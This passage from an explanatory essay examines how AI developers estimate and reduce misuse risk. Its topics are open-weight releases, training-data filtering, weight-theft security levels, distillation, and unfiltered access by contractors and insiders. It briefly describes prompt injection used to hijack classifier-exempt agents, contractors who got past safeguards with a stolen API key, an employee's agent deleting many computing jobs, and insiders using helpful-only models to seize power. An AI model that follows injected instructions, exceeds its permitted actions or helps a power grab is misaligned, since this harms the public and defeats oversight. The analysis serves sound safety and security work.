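After 35 releases the risk would have doubled, and after 70 it would be four times as high. Each developer could truthfully say its own model had made hardly any difference. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in the gpt-oss study and said developers should also consider the absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any single release making a big jump.

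The answer also depends heavily on which earlier model the developer picks for comparison. Moonshot announced an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3, three months older, had solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so on this test K3.1 Pro is far more capable than K3 but no more capable than V4.1-Flash. Nobody outside Moonshot had checked the figures.

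The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot as saying it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company justifies the release partly by saying the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models have classifiers and account monitoring, so not everyone can use the capability their developers have built. For an attacker who can't get past these safeguards, the new model should be compared with the best model he could already download.

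A promise to stay behind the closed models also becomes weaker every time those models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, tested without safeguards, had broken into a simulated company network with fairly serious defences. They succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The newer of the two typically cost $168 per run. AISI listed many caveats, including that no human defenders were watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the models better access than intended. Still, AISI had found in mid-2026 that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones, and an open model could stay behind models like these and still be very good at hacking.

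The marginal risk of the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold includes all the danger of crossing it. If no earlier open model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the first to do so adds all of that danger, and its developer can't point to an equivalent open model that already exists.

A company might still say that a rival would soon publish something similar. That reduces the harm it is responsible for, but not to zero. One person's guess, in the forum post, is that open models able to help amateurs significantly with such weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is). At that rate, publishing three months before a rival would cause 25,000 deaths in expectation. The guess could be badly wrong, but the same reasoning works with any number. It also assumes that the rival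 does publish. If each company publishes because it expects the other to, each may be helping to cause the release it uses as an excuse.

Marginal risk is therefore most useful as a measure when a public model is already as capable and as easy to use. Thinking Machines says that finding its model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing abilities easier to misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes deciding how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context, rather than on precedent.

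### Removing the ability before release

A developer could also accept that safeguards won't survive publication and try to publish a less dangerous model. The most promising method is to filter the training data. This lowers U itself, so it can still help after the weights are public.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents likely to teach dangerous biology. The filtered models did worse on tests of that knowledge and no worse on unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning that knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier methods applied after the main training had achieved less than a tenth of this resistance. But the filtered models could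 still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning.

OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, with discouraging results. Its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

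These results conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a dangerous subject, while OpenAI's comparison looked at the effect of less biology data in general. A model trained on 50 documents containing a fact may learn it as well as one trained on 100. Most of OpenAI's tests also used harmless laboratory questions, which a model could answer without knowing anything about weapons. And gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. However, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were tiny by 2026 standards, and a much better model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

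Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data didn't make gpt-oss worse, which they take as a hopeful sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training it on more biology. This applies only to the kind of biology data they reduced. They warn that restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI's separate filters removed might improve the model further.

Moonshot has provided one of the few comparisons of a very large model with and without security training. K3 kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. Maier reports that the company traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from K3.1 Pro's training but kept the general coding tasks. A similar version trained with the security material and tasks solved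 90.5% of the exploit tasks within three attempts, against 81% for the version intended for release.

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained about 57 points over K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could recover with more training. Even with filtering, K3.1 Pro is much stronger at hacking than the open model Moonshot had published in July.

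Biology may be easier to filter from training data than hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, such as which materials and conditions worked in an experiment. A model learns many of these from specific documents and would struggle to deduce them. Hacking relies more on programming and persistence, which customers want. The gpt-oss study is consistent with this, since the model's hacking failures were mostly general ones that better ordinary training could fix. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers still don't understand which kinds of capability data filtering works for, or how to do it well at large scale.

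Other researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, so that further training doesn't easily remove them. Tamirisa and colleagues reported progress with one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Qi and colleagues examined this and other work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that safeguards could look durable in one test but fail after fairly small changes to the attack. A developer can't show that a safeguard will last by trying a few attacks, because once the weights are public, other people can keep trying different ones indefinitely. As of 2026, it is still unclear how effective safeguards for open models will ultimately be, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

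It also says that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards. Filtering takes work and may remove things that honest customers want, and it does little for the world's safety if a competitor publishes a similar model without it. Filtering brought K3.1 Pro's score below V4.1-Flash's on Moonshot's own hacking test, but anyone who wants the higher-scoring model can download V4.1-Flash.

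## Can developers keep the weights from being stolen?

A developer that keeps its weights private has a better reply to the argument for measuring capability without safeguards than one that publishes them. A thief could remove the model's refusals and run it without classifiers, but would first need a copy. If theft is unlikely enough, almost everyone will have to use the model through the developer's service, where the safeguards work.

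In the earlier invented example, theft added 0.03U to the risk and the public service added 0.1U. Suppose the developer improves the service's safeguards until they stop 99.9% of the harm, and also cuts the chance that everybody ends up with a stolen copy to 0.1% a year. Each channel then adds 0.001U, for a total of 0.002U, leaving internal use aside. Treating the model's unmitigated capability as its risk would overstate that risk by a factor of 500.

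Developers may be able to make theft very unlikely. Customers only need a model's answers, and RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most people who work with weights don't need to read the whole file either. They can use software that lets them run a model without copying it. Developers also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, because theft could give competitors a model that was expensive to train. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

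A company that spends just enough on security to protect its own investment will probably spend too little to protect everyone else. If a terrorist uses stolen weights, most of the damage falls on people outside the company.

### What the security levels mean

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people.

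Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world, though not necessarily against AI companies. A developer that defends well against one category remains exposed to the others, because even excellent software security does little to stop a bribed employee.

The researchers also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each one.

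| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard good practice, such as a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
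| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. One difficulty is that AI companies sell an online service. RAND's design for SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND says developers need more research before they can run that service and meet SL5 at the same time.

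Even at SL5, a developer could plausibly claim only that it would stop most such operations. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights. It is much harder for a company to protect them from its own country's intelligence services if those services are willing to use state power against it.

The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals might never consider them.

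These scores don't give the probability that the formula requires. They rate single steps in a theft, against an average technology company with SL1 security. The experts also disagreed more at higher levels. Some believed that SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Knowing that a developer has reached SL3 therefore shows roughly which attackers it should worry about, but not whether the chance of theft is 3% or 0.1%.

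RAND's researchers suspected that their assessment understated the threat, because they assumed that capable states have methods unknown to the experts. A state that has already built its tools can also use them against one more company quite cheaply, so the cost of developing an attack can be a misleading measure of the threat.

The scores may also be out of date, since RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. By late 2026, AI models could do much more of the hacking, which might let a criminal group attempt attacks that only a state could manage in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, so it isn't clear which side has gained more.

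### Who Anthropic's security is meant to stop

Anthropic states in its safety policies which thieves it is trying to stop, so outsiders can compare its aims with RAND's levels. Its main standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is a set of safeguards and security measures for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic began applying it in May 2025.

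Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 security should protect weights against political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It should also stop states that use broad methods against many targets at once. The standard doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, and it doesn't cover about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

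Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten of the company's controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Staff computers run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold weights. Those systems should reject a stolen login if it is used from outside the approved networks.

Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. It works because the weights are large, running to several terabytes according to Anthropic. In a hypothetical case, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing data to ten megabits per second, the same theft would take about 18 and a half days, giving the security team far longer to notice it. The limit can't be too tight, because the model's answers to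 customers have to leave as well. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The biggest gap in ASL-3 concerns insiders. Anthropic aims to stop what it calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, which means anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

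Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic made the change by amending a footnote and called it minor, but the people it excluded are those who could most easily take the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and SL3 is supposed to stop them. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full without reaching SL3.

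Anthropic has given two different reasons for excluding states that target it from the attackers it aims to stop. The 2025 policy says that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. The February 2026 report says that stopping them would take more investment in security than the company has made so far. Both can be true, but only the first is reassuring, because a state with no use for the model would do little damage by stealing it. Under the second reason, the damage depends on what the state would do with the weights.

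These are also Anthropic's own descriptions of its security, with some details removed for public safety. The omissions are sensible, since a full account would help thieves, but outsiders can't check how well the controls work.

### Why SL4 became a recommendation

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a future model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the company would have to go beyond its existing ASL-3 security standard and protect the weights against theft by states, at a minimum. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that nor an adequate temporary substitute, it promised to delete the weights.

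Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that protection at RAND's SL4 now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain ASL-3 by itself, and it will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead over them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a separate chapter for industry-wide recommendations.

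Anthropic argues that a single company may be unable to reach the higher levels of protection, and quotes RAND's judgement of SL5 as an example. It expects that if it slowed down to improve its security while its competitors carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. It had hoped that governments would act by the time models became this dangerous, but governments have moved slowly.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, defended it in similar terms. According to Williams and Freund, he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that security like SL5 isn't currently possible.

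Another of Anthropic's reasons affects how much anyone can trust its capability tests. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive security measures, or even a pause in development. The company therefore had an incentive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. A rule that ties security to unmitigated capability can distort how capability is measured, especially when the company runs the tests itself. The results are also often debatable. Anthropic says some models have clearly approached its thresholds without clearly passing them.

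The requirement that Anthropic dropped was closer to SL4 than to SL5, which weakens the appeal to SL5. RAND said that SL4 demands much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and that one important component, hardware that protects weights while the model is running, wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. But it didn't say that SL4 was impossible. This supports a more modest defence of the change, which is that reaching SL4 would be slow and expensive. Whether it would be worth doing depends on how much harm a state could do with the weights, and RAND's judgement of SL5 doesn't settle that.

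Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They say that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They add that it could have made less demanding promises, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

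They nevertheless became more positive about the new policy after studying it. They would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow, and the old promise already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't take similar precautions. Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections, and it promised a significant effort to match any competitor with better ones if it can do so at a similar cost. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomes the explicit reference to SL4 and the recommendation that companies guard against all insiders, including the chief executive.

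Williams and Freund are probably right that the old commitment wouldn't have held. But that is a reason to expect weaker security, even if the new policy is honest. Estimates of the chance of theft should now allow for the possibility that Anthropic's models become very useful to states before its security can keep states out.

### The odds of a theft, and of hearing about it

Each developer naturally thinks about its own weights, but the rest of the world has to worry about everybody's. As an invented example, suppose that five developers have equally dangerous models, and that each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

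1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

So there is a 23% chance that at least one developer's weights will be stolen within a year, even though each developer will probably avoid theft. Over three years the chance rises to about 54%.

Real thefts wouldn't be independent, because the developers share many suppliers and one newly discovered flaw might expose several developers at once. If each developer's risk stays at 5% a year, that link between thefts would lower the chance of at least one theft but make several in the same year more likely. In the extreme case, where all five developers lose their weights together or none does, the chance of any theft in a year falls to 5%.

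It is hard to tell from the public record whether 5% is too high or too low. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Like the reported leak of Llama 3.1 405B, these cases involve companies that have published many of their models, so they are weak evidence of how well a company protects weights it never means to share.

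The most serious thefts may also be the hardest to detect. A leak is obvious when someone posts the model online, but a state that steals a copy has strong reasons to keep it secret. RAND reports that intrusions by the most skilled groups usually last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

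How much, then, should a few quiet years reassure anybody? It depends on how often the public would hear about a theft. Keep the five developers and the 5% chance, and suppose that one theft in five becomes public. The chance of a publicly known theft is then 1% for each developer in each year. Over three years, which is 15 chances in all, the probability of hearing nothing is:

0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

Someone who initially considers this world and a world without thefts equally likely should still give the world with thefts a probability of about 46% after three years with no reported thefts. If nine in ten thefts became public, the probability of seeing no reports in the world with thefts would fall to about 50%, and the probability of being in that world would fall to about 33%. A lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that nobody has posted a company's best model on the internet, but it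 is very weak evidence about spying.

### What a thief could do with the weights

A thief needs computing power to run a stolen model, but the cost probably stops few who can get past a developer's security. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The processors that a large model needs would be too expensive for most amateurs, but an amateur is unlikely to have stolen the weights from a well-defended company. Anyone with the resources to do that can probably afford to run the model. The cost matters more if the thief gives the weights away, because amateurs may then have them.

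A stolen model will also add little to what attackers already have once open models catch up with it. If open models stay as close behind closed ones as AISI found in mid-2026, anyone will be able to download an open model about as good at hacking within roughly half a year of the theft.

This would shorten the period in which a theft adds to the risk, because everyone would have access to models as dangerous as the stolen one. The gap is less reassuring if open developers hold back some abilities, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking, or if the thief still has a way into the company and can steal the next model too.

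The most persuasive limit concerns states, whose attacks ASL-3 doesn't try to stop. ASL-3 addresses the danger that a model might help people with basic training make a known type of weapon. A state with its own weapons scientists doesn't need that help, and it may have little reason to use such a weapon. If only states can steal the weights, and they gain little from them, the remaining risk from theft is small even though theft is quite possible.

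The argument is fairly strong for novice-level biology but weak for hacking, because many states already attack foreign networks and could obviously use a model that does it better. Anthropic's policies have never treated hacking as a formal category of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version listed it only as an ability to keep assessing, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped the references to it.

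According to rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), hacking drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August report than anything else did, even though the report has no chapter on it. The post counts the appendix on weight security among the parts affected.

AI research is another exception. A state that wanted to catch up with the leading developers could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI projects. Anthropic's old policy required the company to protect the kind of model most useful for this from theft by states.

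A state that stole the weights might also let them spread, as any thief could, for instance by sharing the model with an allied group that wants a kind of weapon the state doesn't want.

Thieves can steal models that the public has never seen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed an internal model that the company has no plans to release. The safeguards on the public service don't apply to that model.

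Anthropic's 2025 policy required its testers to assume that theft was possible. They had to test versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as better software tools and further training. They also had to leave a margin in case somebody stole the model in the months after testing and improved it. Even a company that thinks theft is unlikely needs to know what a thief could do with its model.

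### Copying the ability without the weights

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND lists this among its attacks specific to AI, along with model extraction, which tries to work out the weights from the outside. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible the attacks specific to AI were.

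Perfect security for the weights wouldn't prevent distillation, because the rival uses the service like any other customer. But the safeguards on that service do help. The developer can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, and RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much each account can ask. If a classifier blocks every answer about making a pathogen, the rival can't train on those answers.

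A distilled copy therefore inherits only what the service revealed in its answers. It doesn't come with the original's classifiers or account monitoring. It may learn to refuse some requests if the rival leaves refusals in the training data, but the rival can easily remove them. It probably best learns skills that appear in thousands of harmless answers, such as programming and careful reasoning.

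Hacking ability may therefore be easier to copy than knowledge of biological weapons, just as it may be harder to filter out of training data. A rival could collect general skills from ordinary programming answers and then add its own training in hacking, but it would have to find the missing biological knowledge somewhere else.

Testing the original model without safeguards is an unreliable way to judge a copy that a rival has distilled from its answers. The result will often be too high, because the copy was trained on only a sample of what the original can do. It could also be too low if the rival combines answers from several models or trains the copy further. Distillation takes more work than theft, because the rival needs another model to start from and enough computing power to train it, while a thief gets the finished model.

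Rivals can also take the ideas behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapt RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They identify 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and define five levels of protection. They warn that the loss of such insights could in some cases make dangerous abilities easier to develop.

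Insights are in some ways harder to protect than weights. Weights can take up several terabytes, but an engineer can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation or a few lines of code, which a limit on outgoing data would not stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that each person knows only what their work requires. Protecting insights from the most capable states could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel.

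Most researchers would hate to work like that, and it would probably slow down all their work, including safety research. The benefit would also be less certain than that of guarding weights, since other people may discover the same technique independently. But if a rival uses stolen insights to build a model, that model won't have the original developer's safeguards, and the rival will decide whether to add any.

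## Which people in and around a developer use models without the filters?

Developers let some people use models without safeguards as part of their work, and a wrong setting can give many more people the same access. None of them has to steal the weights. The developer can cut off their access, but only once it knows they have it.

### Why some people need unfiltered access

Classifiers interfere with much ordinary safety work. Researchers have to switch them off to measure what a model can do without safeguards. Red teams, who attack a model at the developer's request to find weaknesses it can fix, may want to test one layer of protection with the others turned off. Some outside evaluators need the same access. According to rud.is, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with its normal safeguards removed.

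Data contractors are a much larger group. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's sources of training data. Contractors talk to a model and rate its answers, and developers train it on the results. Most of this work is unrelated to weapons, so the typical contractor has a much weaker case than a red-teamer for an exemption from the filters.

Some customers also get exemptions, for instance because their legitimate research keeps setting off the classifiers. In February 2026 Anthropic said it vetted these users manually.

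An outsider might also use somebody else's exemption through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent will read and follow them. If the agent is exempt from the biology classifiers, the attacker could try to make it work on a weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get meaningful help this way. According to rud.is, hijacking agents would also provide free computing for ordinary work, so plenty of people already have a financial reason to try it, and nobody is known to have done it at scale. This is decent evidence that hijacking agents is hard, though somebody who wants a weapon may need only one agent and would tolerate a method too unreliable to make money.

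### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report.

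According to The Next Web, a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking on these platforms. It had also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which would normally have revealed the failure. Without that record, no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

Anthropic admitted that many of the outside companies that had vetted the contractors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with limited resources who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. According to a footnote in the report, a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job with one of these companies before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have given them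 what they needed.

Suppose a public service has a million customers and its classifiers prevent 95% of the harm those customers would otherwise do. If contractors are as likely as customers to be malicious, 50,000 contractors without classifiers add as much risk as the million customers. If the classifiers prevent 99% of the harm, the contractors add five times as much risk as the customers.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

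In February, the assessors mistakenly left out a channel altogether, which amounts to setting its exposure, w, to zero in the earlier formula. Better tests of the classifiers would not have corrected this, because the classifiers could have worked perfectly on the public service and still not filtered requests through the omitted channel. Measuring the model's capability better would not have helped either, because the assessors would still have assumed that only people Anthropic had vetted had unfiltered access. They needed to list everyone who could send the model a request and check which safeguards actually applied to each request.

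Anthropic says that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### What the search found, and what it could have missed

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written to the models on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Clubic, 2026) also reports the remaining 440. Red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of those.

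Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Making a weapon with a model's help would probably take repeated conversations over several weeks.

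This is useful evidence because someone who spent weeks asking openly about a pathogen would have left a long record, giving Sonnet many chances to detect it. Still, the search has some weaknesses.

Red-teamers are the most obvious group. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that someone who wanted dangerous answers might have taken a job as one. That person's conversations could then be among the 378 conversations, of which staff read only 30. If five of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about two thirds of the time. Even reading those five might not have helped much, because a red-teamer's job is to write the kind of request that a malicious person would write.

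A patient person might also never write anything that looks dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports the view of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon and that the danger comes from specialised help with one small step after another. Anthropic similarly justifies keeping customers' data for 30 days by arguing that some harmful projects only become visible across many requests. A search that judges each transcript separately is weakest against this kind of misuse.

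The contractor search found only a handful of dual-use conversations in eleven months. As a rough comparison, Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of customer activity, although it couldn't be certain that anyone involved intended harm. Contractors are paid to rate answers, so few of them would be expected to do advanced virology, and the public service presumably has far more users. The search could also have missed some conversations.

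Even a perfect search that found nothing would be weak evidence about how much the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose one person in a million would try to make one if a model could help. The chance that a random group of 50,000 includes any such person is about 5%. If such people are this rare, Anthropic would probably have found nothing even if its models had answered every question fully.

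That rarity counts against the strong claim that unmitigated capability is the risk. Thousands of barely vetted contractors had unfiltered access to capable models for most of a year, and as far as anyone knows, nothing terrible happened. But they had no particular reason to know the filters were missing. If word had spread, people who wanted dangerous answers could have applied for the jobs, and the contractors would no longer have resembled a random group. Some people do look for weaker safeguards. Leong describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who, after Claude refused to help with a grant application for risky virus research, used VPNs (which disguise a user's location) to try less restricted models.

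The models also improved during and after those eleven months, so that quiet period with the models of 2025 and early 2026 is weaker evidence about later models.

### The contractors who found a key

In a second incident, contractors deliberately went beyond their access. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few people at data-labelling companies were using models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the developer's models.

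The key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only a limited group because of its hacking ability. The model ran without the classifiers that block biology requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors didn't take any weights, reach customer data or break into the company's core networks.

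The press had reported a very similar incident in April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess the model's location. This was probably the same incident, although the press described people guessing the model's address and Anthropic described a stolen key.

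Either way, once Anthropic received a tip, it could end the access by withdrawing the key. The ninety-minute response was very quick, but Anthropic had been unaware of the problem for several weeks before that.

### Could insiders use a model to gain power?

So far the danger has come from people with little influence at the company. Senior insiders could pose a different danger, because they might use a powerful model to gain power for themselves.

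*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed help from many other people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems can do those people's work, the plotters no longer need their consent.

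Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that other people then rely on. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI systems with superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion and weapons development.

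The third route is the most closely related to missing safeguards. A model with refusal training might decline to help with a coup, much as a soldier might disobey an illegal order. A helpful-only version would probably help, and insiders are the most likely to have one.

Anthropic takes part of this concern seriously. It said in its February report that highly automated research, even under human control, could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. In its August report, it gave the example of an authoritarian government that builds a growing lead in AI and uses it to wage war and watch its citizens. That example leaves out the possibility that people at an AI company might be the ones seeking power.

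Testing what a model can do without safeguards is a poor guide to the risk of a coup by insiders, because they gain little advantage from a model if everyone else has one that is equally good. Publishing a model's weights might therefore reduce the danger of a coup while increasing the danger of a biological weapon. A better measure is the gap between what insiders can do with their best model and what everyone else can do with the models available to them.

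For now, that gap looks too small to enable a coup. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), describes a test that uses research problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2, which the company uses only internally, correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Even such a model wouldn't command an army, and rival companies and governments would have strong models of their own.

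The gap could widen quickly if AI began to do most of the research that improves AI. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic considers, this would produce the equivalent of at least a thousandfold scaleup within a year. If that growth were steady, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have about a 30-fold advantage. It is very uncertain whether progress could ever be that fast.

### Who watches the insiders?

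Vetting, logging and divided authority make it harder for insiders to misuse a model, but they work much better against junior staff than against the people in charge.

Vetting is probably most useful against someone who takes a job to misuse a model. It failed for the contractors because Anthropic left it to companies that weren't doing it well enough, which is fairly easy to fix. Vetting can do little about an executive who passed every check years ago and now decides who gets access.

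Logs might catch an insider whom vetting missed. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour, including by its own employees. It intends to have this in place by the time its models can double the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz thinks the company isn't close to completing all the measures it has planned for that point.

Anthropic's existing monitors seem better suited to catching a disobedient model than a dishonest employee. They look mainly for models that deceive their users, sabotage their tasks or weaken the company's security. If an employee asks for something harmful and the model complies, there may be no deception or sabotage to find. Some use also isn't monitored at all. The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging, which was discovered only after one of the employee's agents deleted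 a large number of computing jobs.

If authority is divided, no single person can switch off a safeguard, give himself access and erase the record. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. A similar rule for helpful-only models would force a plotter to recruit or deceive a colleague. Coup plotters have always had to do this, and the rule would restore a little of the protection it provides. It would protect less against a chief executive who can choose which colleague gives the approval.

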